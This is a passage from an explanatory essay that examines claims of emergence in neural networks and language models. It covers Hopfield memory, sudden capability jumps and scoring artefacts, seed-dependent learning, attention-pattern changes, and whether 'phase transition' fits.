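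$$x_i \leftarrow \text{sign}\Big(\sum_j T_{ij}\, x_j\Big)$$

Suppose we store two patterns, A and B, in eight units, and then start the network from a copy of A in which unit 1 is wrong:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pattern B | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Weight to unit 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
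| Damaged copy of A | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Unit 1 agrees with unit 2 in both patterns, so the weight between them is 2. It differs from units 7 and 8 in both, so those weights are −2. It agrees with each of the other units in one pattern and differs in the other, so those weights are 0. The total for unit 1 is (2 × 1) + (−2 × −1) + (−2 × −1) = 6. This is positive, so unit 1 changes to +1. Each of the other seven units already has the same sign as its total, so nothing else changes and the network has restored A. The same weights would also restore a damaged copy of B.

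Hopfield showed that recall always comes to an end, using a quantity that also describes the energy of some magnets:

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i \neq j} T_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

$E$ falls every time a unit changes. In the example, $E$ falls from −12 to −24. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) compares recall to rolling downhill, with the memories at the bottoms of the slopes.

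The memory can hold only a few patterns for its size. In simulations with 100 units, Hopfield found that the network recalled five random patterns almost perfectly. With 15 patterns, about half came back with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into quite different patterns. Hopfield estimated the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit, and *Neural networks* (2023) gives it as about 0.14. Above 0.138, according to *Learning About Learning* (2026), one unstable unit can set off an avalanche of changes that ruins recall.

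These limits allow for a few errors. *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (2026) gives a limit of about $N/(2 \ln N)$ patterns for reliable recall without errors in a network of $N$ units. A network of 1,000 units can therefore hold about 140 patterns with a few errors, but only about 72 without any.

Hopfield also tried 30-unit networks with random weights, which hold no memories. They usually settled down anyway. With one set of weights, 50 different starts all led to the same two or three final states. Settling into a few states is therefore a collective effect that needs no stored information. Tolerance of damage is collective too. When Hopfield kept only one direction of each two-way connection, the network made more errors but still worked.

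Hopfield supplied the content of the network's memories. After he stored five patterns in 30 units, about 85% of random starts ended in one of those patterns or its exact reverse. Another 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. One version with 100 units stored the most information when it held about 13 patterns, or 1,300 bits. Errors reduced the recoverable information to about 1,250 bits. Hopfield assumed that in an animal the weights would come from "previous experience (or inheritance)".

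Hopfield's formula stores patterns directly in the weights. Training a language model instead searches for weights that predict well, and this search can find a method, such as one for addition, that also works on sums that weren't in the training text. Hopfield's network is therefore a poor guide to how far a language model can generalize beyond its training data.

### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in emergence

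Krakauer and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish two kinds of emergence. In knowledge-out emergence, structure arises from many simple, nearly identical parts. For example, silicon and oxygen atoms under high pressure form quartz, which produces a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed, trained or selected the atoms for this. In knowledge-in emergence, a system draws structure from a complex environment through learning or evolution, which adjusts its parts individually. Language models belong to the knowledge-in group.

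Krakauer and colleagues accept that knowledge-in systems, such as Hopfield's kind of memory and flocks of birds, can be emergent. But they want more evidence for these systems, because training may simply have programmed the behaviour. In the extreme case, a model would have a separate internal variable for every detail of its environment, without summarising any of them. They also note that the more information about the world language contains, the less surprising it is that a model trained on language contains some of that information.

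Krakauer and colleagues say that the term emergence usually applies when at least some of these five conditions hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more parts of the same kind leads to a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly into a new organisation as some control variable changes.
- **Compression:** the system forms a compressed internal representation and uses it to work better.
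- **Novel bases:** the system finds a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build descriptions of everything it encounters.
- **Generalisation:** abilities from one task help the system with different ones.

All but the last of these conditions concern internal organisation, so test scores can't establish them. In 2025 Krakauer and colleagues found suggestive but incomplete evidence that language models meet the conditions. The Othello model may satisfy the compression condition, unless its many rules of thumb are too loose a collection to count. As evidence of generalisation, Krakauer and colleagues cite models trained on language that could continue a series of measurements from a physical system without further training.

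One reply is that evolution puts knowledge into organisms, much as training puts it into networks. Krakauer and colleagues agree, and they class Turing patterns in organisms with language models as knowledge-in systems. This is a good answer to the claim that a network's abilities are fake because training put them there, since the same reasoning would make a bird's ability to fly fake. But the reply also weakens the original analogy. If brains and embryos depend on what selection has stored in the genome, they are no longer examples of simple rules alone producing useful abilities. Defenders of the analogy can use brains to show that knowledge-in systems may be impressive, or crystals to show that order may arise without stored knowledge, but neither example shows both.

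Kimi K2's weights take up about 1,300 times as much space as the human genome. This comparison is unfair because the genome doesn't include what a person has learned, which nobody knows how to measure in bytes.

### Havlík's case for emergence

Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that neural networks have emergent properties in the same sense as systems in physics, chemistry and biology. How an artificial neuron works is well understood, yet a network of them can learn to recognise cats that were not in its training data. No single neuron or layer has this ability, which is spread across the whole network's weights.

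Havlík adds that networks, like the weather and other complex systems, are nonlinear and extremely sensitive to small changes. Networks are nonlinear because their units do more than take weighted sums, and Summers and Dinneen found this sensitivity in networks. Havlík thinks people who debate how to score tests miss this deeper similarity to other complex systems.

The argument from sensitivity is weak. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, tiny changes affected which photographs a network got wrong but hardly affected how many. The network's ability to sort photographs stayed stable, so sensitivity doesn't explain it. We also can't tell where an ability came from by finding that it is spread across the weights. Hopfield put every memory into his network himself, and each one is spread across the weights.

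Havlík's argument about how the parts relate to the whole is stronger. Nobody can find cat recognition by examining one unit, whatever the source of the training data. Krakauer and colleagues ask where the structure came from and whether a simpler description of it exists. A network could get almost all its content from its data and still store that content in a way that only the whole network makes usable, as Hopfield's does. But Havlík goes too far in treating emergent phenomena as "brute empirical facts". Anthropic's researchers have partly explained how Claude adds two numbers, and further explanations may follow.

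### Is the training procedure the simple rule?

The analogy is easier to defend if we compare the automaton to training instead of to the finished network. The weights would correspond to the pattern on the grid, and gradient descent to the rule that changes it. The gradient descent rule fits on one line, and training starts from random weights.

The resemblance is very close for AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, without any human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of chess and the learning method are both short, yet the trained network takes up megabytes and plays better than any person.

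In classical information theory, AlphaZero's training created almost no information. Someone with unlimited computing power could regenerate the weights from the short program that trained it, so the weights contain little more information than the program does. Finzi and colleagues find this unsatisfactory and propose a measure called epiplexity, which depends on how much computing power the observer has. It is roughly the length of the predictive program that the observer would do best to learn from the data, and it excludes whatever still looks random to them.

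Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata. Language models received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under Rule 15, which produces periodic behaviour, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under Rule 30, whose output looks random, they made no progress. Under Rule 54, which Finzi and colleagues put in class 4, the loss kept falling slowly, a sign that there was a lot of structure to learn.

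In another experiment with Rule 54, one model had to give the answer directly, while another could work through the intermediate rows. At first the direct model did better, probably by learning about gliders and their collisions. Once the computing budget passed a threshold, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, probably because it had learned the much shorter solution of applying the rule itself repeatedly. A model with less computing power thus has to learn more about the automaton's large-scale patterns, as a substitute for running the rule.

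A short rule can produce a lot of learnable structure, but language models also need text, which determines what counts as an error in the first stage of training. The training procedure may fit on one line, but the full recipe also includes the text, which may be 15 trillion tokens long. Reinforcement learning brings language models somewhat closer to AlphaZero. When developers reward a model for code that runs correctly, some of the information comes from running the code rather than from a human author. However, this training starts with weights that already reflect the text.

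A model can also learn methods that the source of its data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on murder mysteries. To predict the murderer's name at the end, a reader has to work it out from the clues, but the author may have chosen the murderer before writing the clues.

In a simple test, a short program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table giving the probability of each symbol following each other one. The language model had access to only part of the table. It learned to use the probabilities it had and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The program never estimated anything, so knowledge-in emergence can involve more than copying.

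### Language models trained on automata

If automata can produce learnable structure, a language model might learn something useful from them. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained separate copies of GPT-2 on different elementary rules. Each copy saw 100 cells over 60 steps and learned to predict what came next. They then froze the inside of each network and trained only its input and output layers on three new tasks. Two were puzzles, one easy and one hard, about shapes that change on a grid, and the third was to predict the moves of strong chess players.

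Copies trained on rules in classes 3 and 4 learned the puzzles faster, on average, than those trained on classes 1 and 2, and the class 4 copies did best at chess. Some chaotic rules, including Rules 105, 146 and 150, led to poor results on the hard puzzle and at chess. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training works best on rules between order and chaos. They conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity".

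The evidence is too weak to support such a large claim. Most of the copies solved the puzzles almost perfectly after enough training, so the rules mainly affected how fast they learned. The frozen layers had not been trained on chess, and the copies learned it from human games through the layers trained later. Zhang and colleagues also cite Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield's 1993 experiment as evidence that rules near the edge of chaos are better at complex tasks, but that experiment failed to reproduce Packard's result.

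The frozen layers seem to have contributed something fairly general. The current row is always enough to calculate the next one, but copies trained on more complex rules paid more attention to the ten most recent rows. Zhang and colleagues suspect that combining information from several steps helped with the new tasks. Copies trained to predict one step ahead did better than copies trained to predict five steps ahead, although the researchers had expected the one-step task to be too easy to teach much.

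*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on automata first helps a model learn ordinary text. The automata had a 12-by-12 grid and ten states per cell. Each sequence used a different local rule, which was a small neural network with random weights. The researchers discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less, because these were too predictable. Models trained on 164 million tokens of the remaining sequences and then on text. The largest model had 3 billion weights and trained on up to 98 billion tokens of text.

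With the automata, the largest model finished with a perplexity about 6% lower than without them. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so the loss was about 0.06 lower. The model also needed only about five-eighths as many tokens to reach the ordinary model's final result. In a separate comparison, starting with 164 million tokens of automata worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of extra text. The gains in reasoning were smaller. Given 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, a model with 1.6 billion weights solved 37.9% of the problems with the automata and 36.6% without them.

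Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the network before it started on text, to find out what had carried over from the automata. Resetting the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, removed the most benefit. Keeping some of the other layers made the results on web text slightly worse, perhaps because those layers had stored details specific to automata. Fairly simple automata prepared models best for computer code, while more complex ones prepared them best for web text.

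Lee and colleagues' explanation is that every sequence followed a new hidden rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the first part and apply it to the rest. Continuing a text often requires something similar, such as recognizing the pattern of a list and extending it.

Both studies used automata to generate training data. They show that a model can learn some of what it usually learns from human text from the output of rules with no meaning and no human author, but they don't show that a language model works like an automaton inside. In Krakauer and colleagues' terms, the products of knowledge-out emergence became the input for knowledge-in emergence. But in Lee and colleagues' largest experiment, automata generated less than 0.2% of the tokens, and the model could not have learned facts such as which country lies south of Rwanda from that data.

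### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They define intelligence as solving many kinds of problems quickly and with little effort, using a few compact ideas that can be adapted to new uses. Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists have used, through analogies, to describe gravity, electric charge, sound and light. A calculator is very capable, but it cannot connect its functions in this way. They add that gifted mathematicians are often rather poor at calculation.

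Krakauer and colleagues also stressed in 2025 how quickly people learn from instruction. Monkeys and humans can learn two sets of associations between symbols by trial and error, and both end up with a similar arrangement of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. A person who hears the rule in words can form that arrangement within minutes. They said nobody had demonstrated anything like this in a language model. A prompt immediately changes a model's behavior, so the missing evidence was about the model's internal structure.

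Krakauer and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models showed emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence was unproven. They questioned whether the models' abilities were new and general or depended on memorised examples and shortcuts. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken part of this argument, because the models can't have memorised their refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The comparison with calculators is also much harder to defend now, since a calculator only carries out the functions engineers gave it, while these models found arguments that specialists had missed for decades.

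The requirement of economy is less affected. Claude needed millions of tokens to find its algorithm for 3-SAT, and OpenAI's system failed on most of the problems it tried. Since Krakauer and colleagues include low effort in their definition of intelligence, a system could prove more theorems than any living mathematician and still not qualify. People who judge intelligence by results will find that definition too narrow.

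The proofs also don't show whether the models use a few compact ideas internally or very many special cases. Researchers could look for an internal variable that works like the inverse square law, in that a model uses it for several unrelated kinds of problems. Suppressing that variable should make the model worse at all of those problems.

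## Sudden capability gains and the comparison with phase transitions

Because researchers can't look inside a language model until it has been trained, some forecasters have turned to physics to predict what the next one will do. Steinhardt (2022) applies Anderson's idea that more is different to AI in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, an essay in the series "More Is Different for AI". He predicts that AI systems will keep changing qualitatively as they get larger, often in surprising ways.

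Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any change in kind that comes from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" only when the change is sharp. Specialised work emerged gradually. In small populations nearly everyone had to farm or hunt, and as populations grew denser, more and more people could do something else. Uranium, by contrast, has a sharp transition. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. If each split causes 0.9 more on average, the number of splits per round falls from 1,000 to about five after 50 rounds, whereas with an average of 1.1 it rises to about 117,000. Adding uranium raises this average gradually, because fewer neutrons escape, but the reaction switches from dying out to growing as the average passes 1.

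A week later, in *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (2022), Steinhardt described the forecast about AI as a special case of a general phenomenon in the physical sciences. The examples make it reasonable to expect some surprises from larger models. But uranium and farming change for unrelated reasons, so we can't use them to predict which abilities a model will gain, at what size, or how suddenly. Physicists can calculate how much uranium a chain reaction needs because they have measured how neutrons behave. To forecast language models' abilities in the same way, researchers would need a comparable measurement.

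### A small model that learned to spell

Hong and Hong (2025) rely on Anderson even more heavily in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They write that Anderson's thesis "legitimizes the expectation" that large neural systems may reorganise abruptly, in ways that nobody could predict from single neurons. Anderson's argument did not depend on abruptness, so the support for that part of their claim has to come from their measurements.

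Researchers trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the training with five random seeds. At regular intervals they had the model write 30,000 characters, and they counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. Early on, the model mostly produced single letters and fragments such as "th" and "yo". By step 250 it was writing "to", "is" and "my", and by step 350 "you", "the" and "and". The average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of its misspellings peaked near step 250 and then fell sharply, but none of these changes were visible in the loss curve.

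Hong and Hong's main evidence for a phase transition is the index of dispersion. They cut the text into stretches of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. Rare, independent events would give a result near 1, and a lower result means more even counts. The index fell from about 1 to well below 1 for correct words, and rose from below 1 to about 1 for misspellings. Hong and Hong interpret these changes as a shift from random to orderly use of words.

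Most of the swap would happen anyway. Suppose each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a stretch then has mean $21p$ and variance $21p(1-p)$, so

$$D_{\text{correct}} = 1-p, \qquad D_{\text{misspelled}} = p$$

As $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first index falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Any model that learns to spell will show this swap, whether it learns suddenly or slowly. Hong and Hong's model moved from fragments to words within a fairly short part of its training. But they tested only one size of model, so they could not check whether the change becomes sharper in larger ones, as it would in a phase transition.

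### The jumps of 2022

Sudden gains became famous through comparisons of finished models of different sizes. In 2022 a large group of researchers published BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that scores on most tasks rose smoothly with model size, but on some they stayed near zero up to a certain size and then jumped. The researchers called this "breakthrough" behaviour.

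*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered similar results for several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and listed 137 emergent abilities. In Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, members of the team traced the idea back to Anderson's essay and asked whether further scaling would produce more such abilities.

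The standard example is three-digit addition, where accuracy went from 8% to 80% between the two largest models in the series. Berti and colleagues credit this result to a separate 2022 study by Deep Ganguli and colleagues. The largest model had more than 13 times as many weights as the next largest, so accuracy may have jumped at a particular size or risen steadily across the gap.

Some of the jumps also depended on how researchers asked the questions. Wei and colleagues found that certain techniques, such as having a model write out its working, gave large benefits only in models with about 100 billion weights or more. Sheng Lu and colleagues later tested four families of models on 22 tasks without worked examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, the models did little better than chance on all but two tasks. So some of what looked like many separate new abilities may have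 been a single ability to pick up a task from examples. Later models do far better, so this result applies more to the jumps of 2022 than to what models can do now.

### The objection about scoring

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and the examiner accepts it only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

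| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

An improvement in per-token accuracy from 0.8 to 0.99 therefore looks like a sudden jump from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. The jump looks even larger when answers are longer. At a per-token accuracy of 0.9, a model gets 73% of three-token answers right but only 4% of thirty-token ones.

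This also explains how accuracy can rise steeply while loss falls smoothly. If the loss per token is $L = -\ln p$, a model produces the whole ten-token answer with probability $e^{-10L}$. As $L$ falls steadily, accuracy can stay close to zero for a long time and then rise sharply.

Small tests make the effect worse. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce a perfect ten-token answer about once in a thousand attempts. On a test with 100 questions, it will score zero about nine times out of ten and seem to have no ability.

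Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the tokens that needed changing to correct each answer, the models improved gradually with size. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) reproduces their curves for addition, where performance improves more predictably under this softer measure. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* reports that the team also examined 29 scoring methods, most of which showed no emergence, according to Berti and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by scoring them harshly enough.

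The arithmetic is correct, but the jumps still matter. A bookkeeper needs every digit of a sum to be right, and an attack on a computer system either works or fails. The objection is mainly useful because it suggests a way to forecast some jumps. Researchers can measure the accuracy per token in small models, extrapolate it, and calculate the accuracy for whole answers. The simple formula $p^{10}$ can underestimate the accuracy for whole answers when mistakes come in clusters, for example because a model either knows a method or doesn't.

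Zhilin Zhao points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that combining easy and hard questions in one score can also create a false jump. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. A small model gets 70% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, a medium model gets 60% and 40%, and a large one gets 80% and 70%. The overall scores are 50%, 50% and 75%. The medium model seems no better than the small one, although it did better on the hard questions.

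### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Berti and colleagues think that Schaeffer's team went too far. They object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, it has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The objection is fair if the measure is meant to test skill. It matters less for forecasting, where a measure is useful if it improves steadily and lets us predict the exact score.

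Berti and colleagues also criticise the definition of a jump used by Schaeffer's team, which required the difference between the best and worst scores to be more than 100 times the typical step from one model to the next. They suggest that 20 times might be enough. But in their own example of an obvious jump, with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the difference is only 8.5 times the typical step, so it would meet neither threshold.

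Better evidence comes from tasks that show a jump even when the score is continuous. Wei and colleagues had already compared accuracy with smoother measures and found that many jumps disappeared. Some remained even when models could earn partial credit, including jumps in translating French into English and in identifying chemical elements. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues later trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and measured the probability each gave to the correct option in multiple-choice exams. This probability also rose abruptly. Scores stayed close to chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, which was about the same for all three sizes.

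Du's result suggests tracking loss instead of the number of weights, but loss is not always enough. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same average loss but very different abilities after a change in the kind of text.

Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. If the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share it began to learn them, and the change appeared in the loss as well as in test scores. They plausibly attribute the threshold to a model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever lowers the loss most. On this account, when biographies are rare, storing another pattern from the web text lowers the loss more than storing a biography.

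In contrast, a much broader survey by Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. It covered 1,186 models on six of them and 4,569 models on six harder ones. On some benchmarks, scores even fell as models grew. However, the models came from many developers who used different data and methods. If each model family jumps at a different size, combining their scores could smooth out the jumps.

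*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. That seems right, so it makes sense to check any new jump with a continuous measure before looking for a deeper cause.

### Success that depends on the random seed

A jump can also come from training only one model of each size. Rosie Zhao and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues describe, trained between 200 and 250 small transformers at each of several sizes, using different random seeds, on tasks such as counting and addition. They then tested the models on longer inputs than those in training. Near the size where the ability seemed to appear, some models did well and others failed, with few in between.

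The following invented numbers show what this does to a scaling curve. Suppose that a successful model scores 90% and a failed one 10%:

| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a training run succeeds | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 18% | 34% | 58% | 82% |
| Most common score | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

The average score rises steadily with model size, but the most common score jumps. A developer who trains one model of each size will see a single clean jump about 71% of the time, but it could come at the second, third or fourth size. Two developers using the same methods could therefore both report a sharp threshold but disagree about where it is.

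Rosie Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They took two existing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, replaced some of the weights with random values, and continued training with 80 different seeds on a mix of news text and exam questions. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of counting correct answers, so harsh scoring had not created the split.

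In these experiments, the group of successful models first appeared quite abruptly as size increased, which suggests that, despite the randomness, a model needs some minimum capacity before any seed can succeed. But that minimum can lie well below the size at which a typical run succeeds, so if one small model fails, another of the same size might still learn the task with a different seed.

### What changes inside the network

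Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. They studied five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each.

In one test, the prompt contained a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. All ten models with 160 million weights learned to do this, as did all ten with 410 million, but some smaller models never did. The larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from seed to seed. The probability a model assigned to the correct token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two checkpoints, usually 1,000 training steps apart.

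The jump coincided with a change in the network's attention heads. For each token, a head divides its attention among all the earlier tokens. Before the jump, the important heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token that the model had to copy.

To test whether the new attention patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the last checkpoint before the jump and the first one after it. They then made 16 heads in the earlier checkpoint use the attention patterns from the later one, leaving all the weights unchanged. With this change, the earlier checkpoint performed nearly as well as the later one.

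The same method worked for completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name in a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On this last task, a model attended heavily to "John" before the jump and mostly to "Mary" afterwards. Even at around 124 million weights, the models trained from most seeds had not learned to do this by the end of training.

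This is good evidence that learning where to attend was holding these models back. However, the researchers chose the 16 heads because changing them had the largest effect, and the attention patterns came from a model that could already do the task. Most of the tests used a single prompt. When the researchers tried several prompts for the copying task, the jumps came at different times, and the important heads overlapped only partly, though about five times as much as chance would predict. A model's general ability to copy may therefore grow more gradually than its success on any one prompt.

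### Why learning where to look can be abrupt

Baherwani and colleagues then built tasks in which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, the model saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each new bit was 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits were 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing only two of the three input bits doesn't help predict the answer, so a model gains almost nothing until it attends to all three. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, each time because the model had learned one more output bit.

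The task was hardest when each output depended on about half the inputs. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. With eight bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in fewer than 1,000 steps.

Another experiment used cellular automata with four colours. The model received the rows of an automaton as one long sequence and had to infer from the earlier rows which of 256 local rules was in use. Each cell depended only on three neighbouring cells in the row above. But in a row of 512 cells, those three cells are about 512 tokens back in the sequence, so a local rule in the automaton becomes a long-range dependency for the language model.

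With very short rows, the loss fell smoothly. Longer rows produced a plateau followed by a drop, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers again guided the model's attention, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length. The rules were equally simple at every row length, so the plateau's length depended on how long the model took to find the relevant cells.

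Models with more attention heads did better on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. This could explain why larger Pythia models gained abilities sooner. The researchers also tried training models on automata before ordinary text, as Lee and colleagues had done. Across four seeds, these models learned to complete repeated words sooner, but the earlier training did not consistently help with numbered lists.

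All the Pythia models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and the tasks were elementary. It is not known whether the ability to prove a theorem depends on a few attention patterns in the same way. The timing may also be less random than these results suggest. Van der Wal and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, although a few runs differed a lot.

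A sudden change in behaviour can also come from a gradual change inside the model. In grokking, a small network quickly learns the sums in its training data but gets almost all new sums wrong. Much later, its accuracy on new sums rises sharply. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the general method that one such network had learned, then looked for it at earlier checkpoints. The method had developed gradually over the long period when the scores hardly changed. Accuracy jumped when this method became dominant and the network lost the answers it had memorised.

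### Why the overall loss stays smooth

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model to explain how pretraining loss can fall smoothly even if models gain abilities in jumps. In their account, a network learns many separate skills, each of them all at once. Some skills help with a large share of the text and others with very little, and the network learns the most useful ones first. The loss depends on how often predicting the text requires a skill that the network still lacks.

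For a simple version, suppose that the $k$th most useful skill matters for a share $p_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$ of all predictions. The first skill then matters for half of them, the second for a sixth and the third for a twelfth. After the network has learned $n$ skills, the share of predictions that need a missing skill is

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

| Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill | Reduction in that share from the next skill |
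|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 9% |
| 99 | 1% | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Each new skill lowers the loss visibly when there are only a few, but the drops are too small to see when there are hundreds. If the number of skills also grows in proportion to the size of the model, the loss follows a smooth curve like the scaling laws that developers use, although every skill arrives suddenly.

Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Michaud and colleagues identified continuing a numbered list as one such skill in the Pythia models, and Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that the models learned it abruptly. But the explanation assumes that skills are separate and that models learn the most useful ones first. The experiments with attention suggest that difficulty matters too, since a model may take a long time to learn a useful skill if the relevant tokens are hard to find. To predict when a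 particular skill will appear, we would need to know both how often it helps and how hard it is to learn, and we can't get either from the loss curve.

### What would count as a phase transition

Physicists describe a phase transition with a control variable, which changes gradually, and an order parameter, which measures how the material is organised. For an iron magnet, the control variable is temperature and the order parameter is how strongly the iron is magnetised. In a piece of iron with only a few atoms, magnetisation changes smoothly with temperature. The change becomes sharper as the piece gets larger, but a true break exists only in the limit of infinite size. An ordinary magnet has so many atoms that we can't distinguish its transition from a true break.

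A single artificial unit can have a transition of this kind. Give a unit with $N$ weights and no bias a set of $P$ random examples, and label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. In 1965 the engineer Thomas Cover calculated the probability that some choice of weights gets every label right:

$$2^{1-P} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \binom{P-1}{k}$$

| Examples per weight | 5 weights | 50 weights | 500 weights |
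|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 77% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.4 | 27% | 3% | less than one in 100 million |

The control variable is the number of examples per weight, and the order parameter is the probability of success. The change always takes place around 2, and it becomes sharper as the unit gets larger. Physicists call the general version of this test finite-size scaling. Zhilin Zhao writes it as

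$$A_N(\lambda) \approx F\big((\lambda - \lambda_c)\, N^{1/\nu}\big)$$

Here $A_N$ is the order parameter for a system of size $N$, $\lambda$ is the control variable, $\lambda_c$ is its critical value, and $\nu$ describes how quickly the transition sharpens as $N$ grows. If the formula holds, the curves for all large systems coincide when stretched by the right amount. For the single unit, $\lambda_c$ is 2 and $\nu$ is 2, so a unit with four times as many weights has a transition half as wide.

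Language models fit this description only partly:

| | Magnet | Models of different sizes | One model during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control variable | Temperature | Number of weights | Training steps |
| Order parameter | Magnetisation | Usually a test score | Probability of the right answer |
| Size of the system | Number of atoms | Also the number of weights | Number of weights |
| Effect of a larger system | A sharper change | No separate test is possible | An earlier change; sharpening not established |

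The comparison that made "emergent abilities" famous has a basic problem because, in a plot of scores against model size, size is both the control variable and the size of the system. Nobody can vary one while holding the other fixed, whereas a physicist can hold the temperature fixed and study larger and larger magnets. Training steps, or the share of some kind of text in the training data, are better control variables because researchers can repeat the experiment with larger models.

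To justify the term "phase transition", researchers would have to choose an order parameter before looking for the jump, preferably one that describes the inside of the network, and then show that the change sharpens in a regular way as models grow. Krakauer and colleagues are encouraged by work in progress by Guth and Ménard on an image-processing network, in which a peak in the error coincided with a change in the statistical pattern of the weights.

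The comparison with phase transitions fits some small networks more closely. Noa Rubin and colleagues studied grokking in a two-layer network and derived equations in which a memorising solution and a general one compete. At a critical point, the general solution becomes favoured, as ice does when water is cold enough. The collapse of recall in an overfull Hopfield network is another well-understood case. For large language models, "phase transition" is still mostly a metaphor. Hong and Hong cite a review in which Yasaman Bahri and colleagues urge the same caution about deep learning in general, because a network in training is far from the settled state that the standard theory of phase transitions assumes.

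### Forecasting the next jump

Steinhardt's general prediction has held up well. Larger models did gain abilities that few people expected, and by the autumn of 2026 they were proving theorems that specialists had failed to prove. But one could have predicted the gains in mathematics just as well by extending Aaronson's sequence of GPT models. The comparison with physics adds the idea that some gains will be sudden, but it gives no way to calculate which ones or when.

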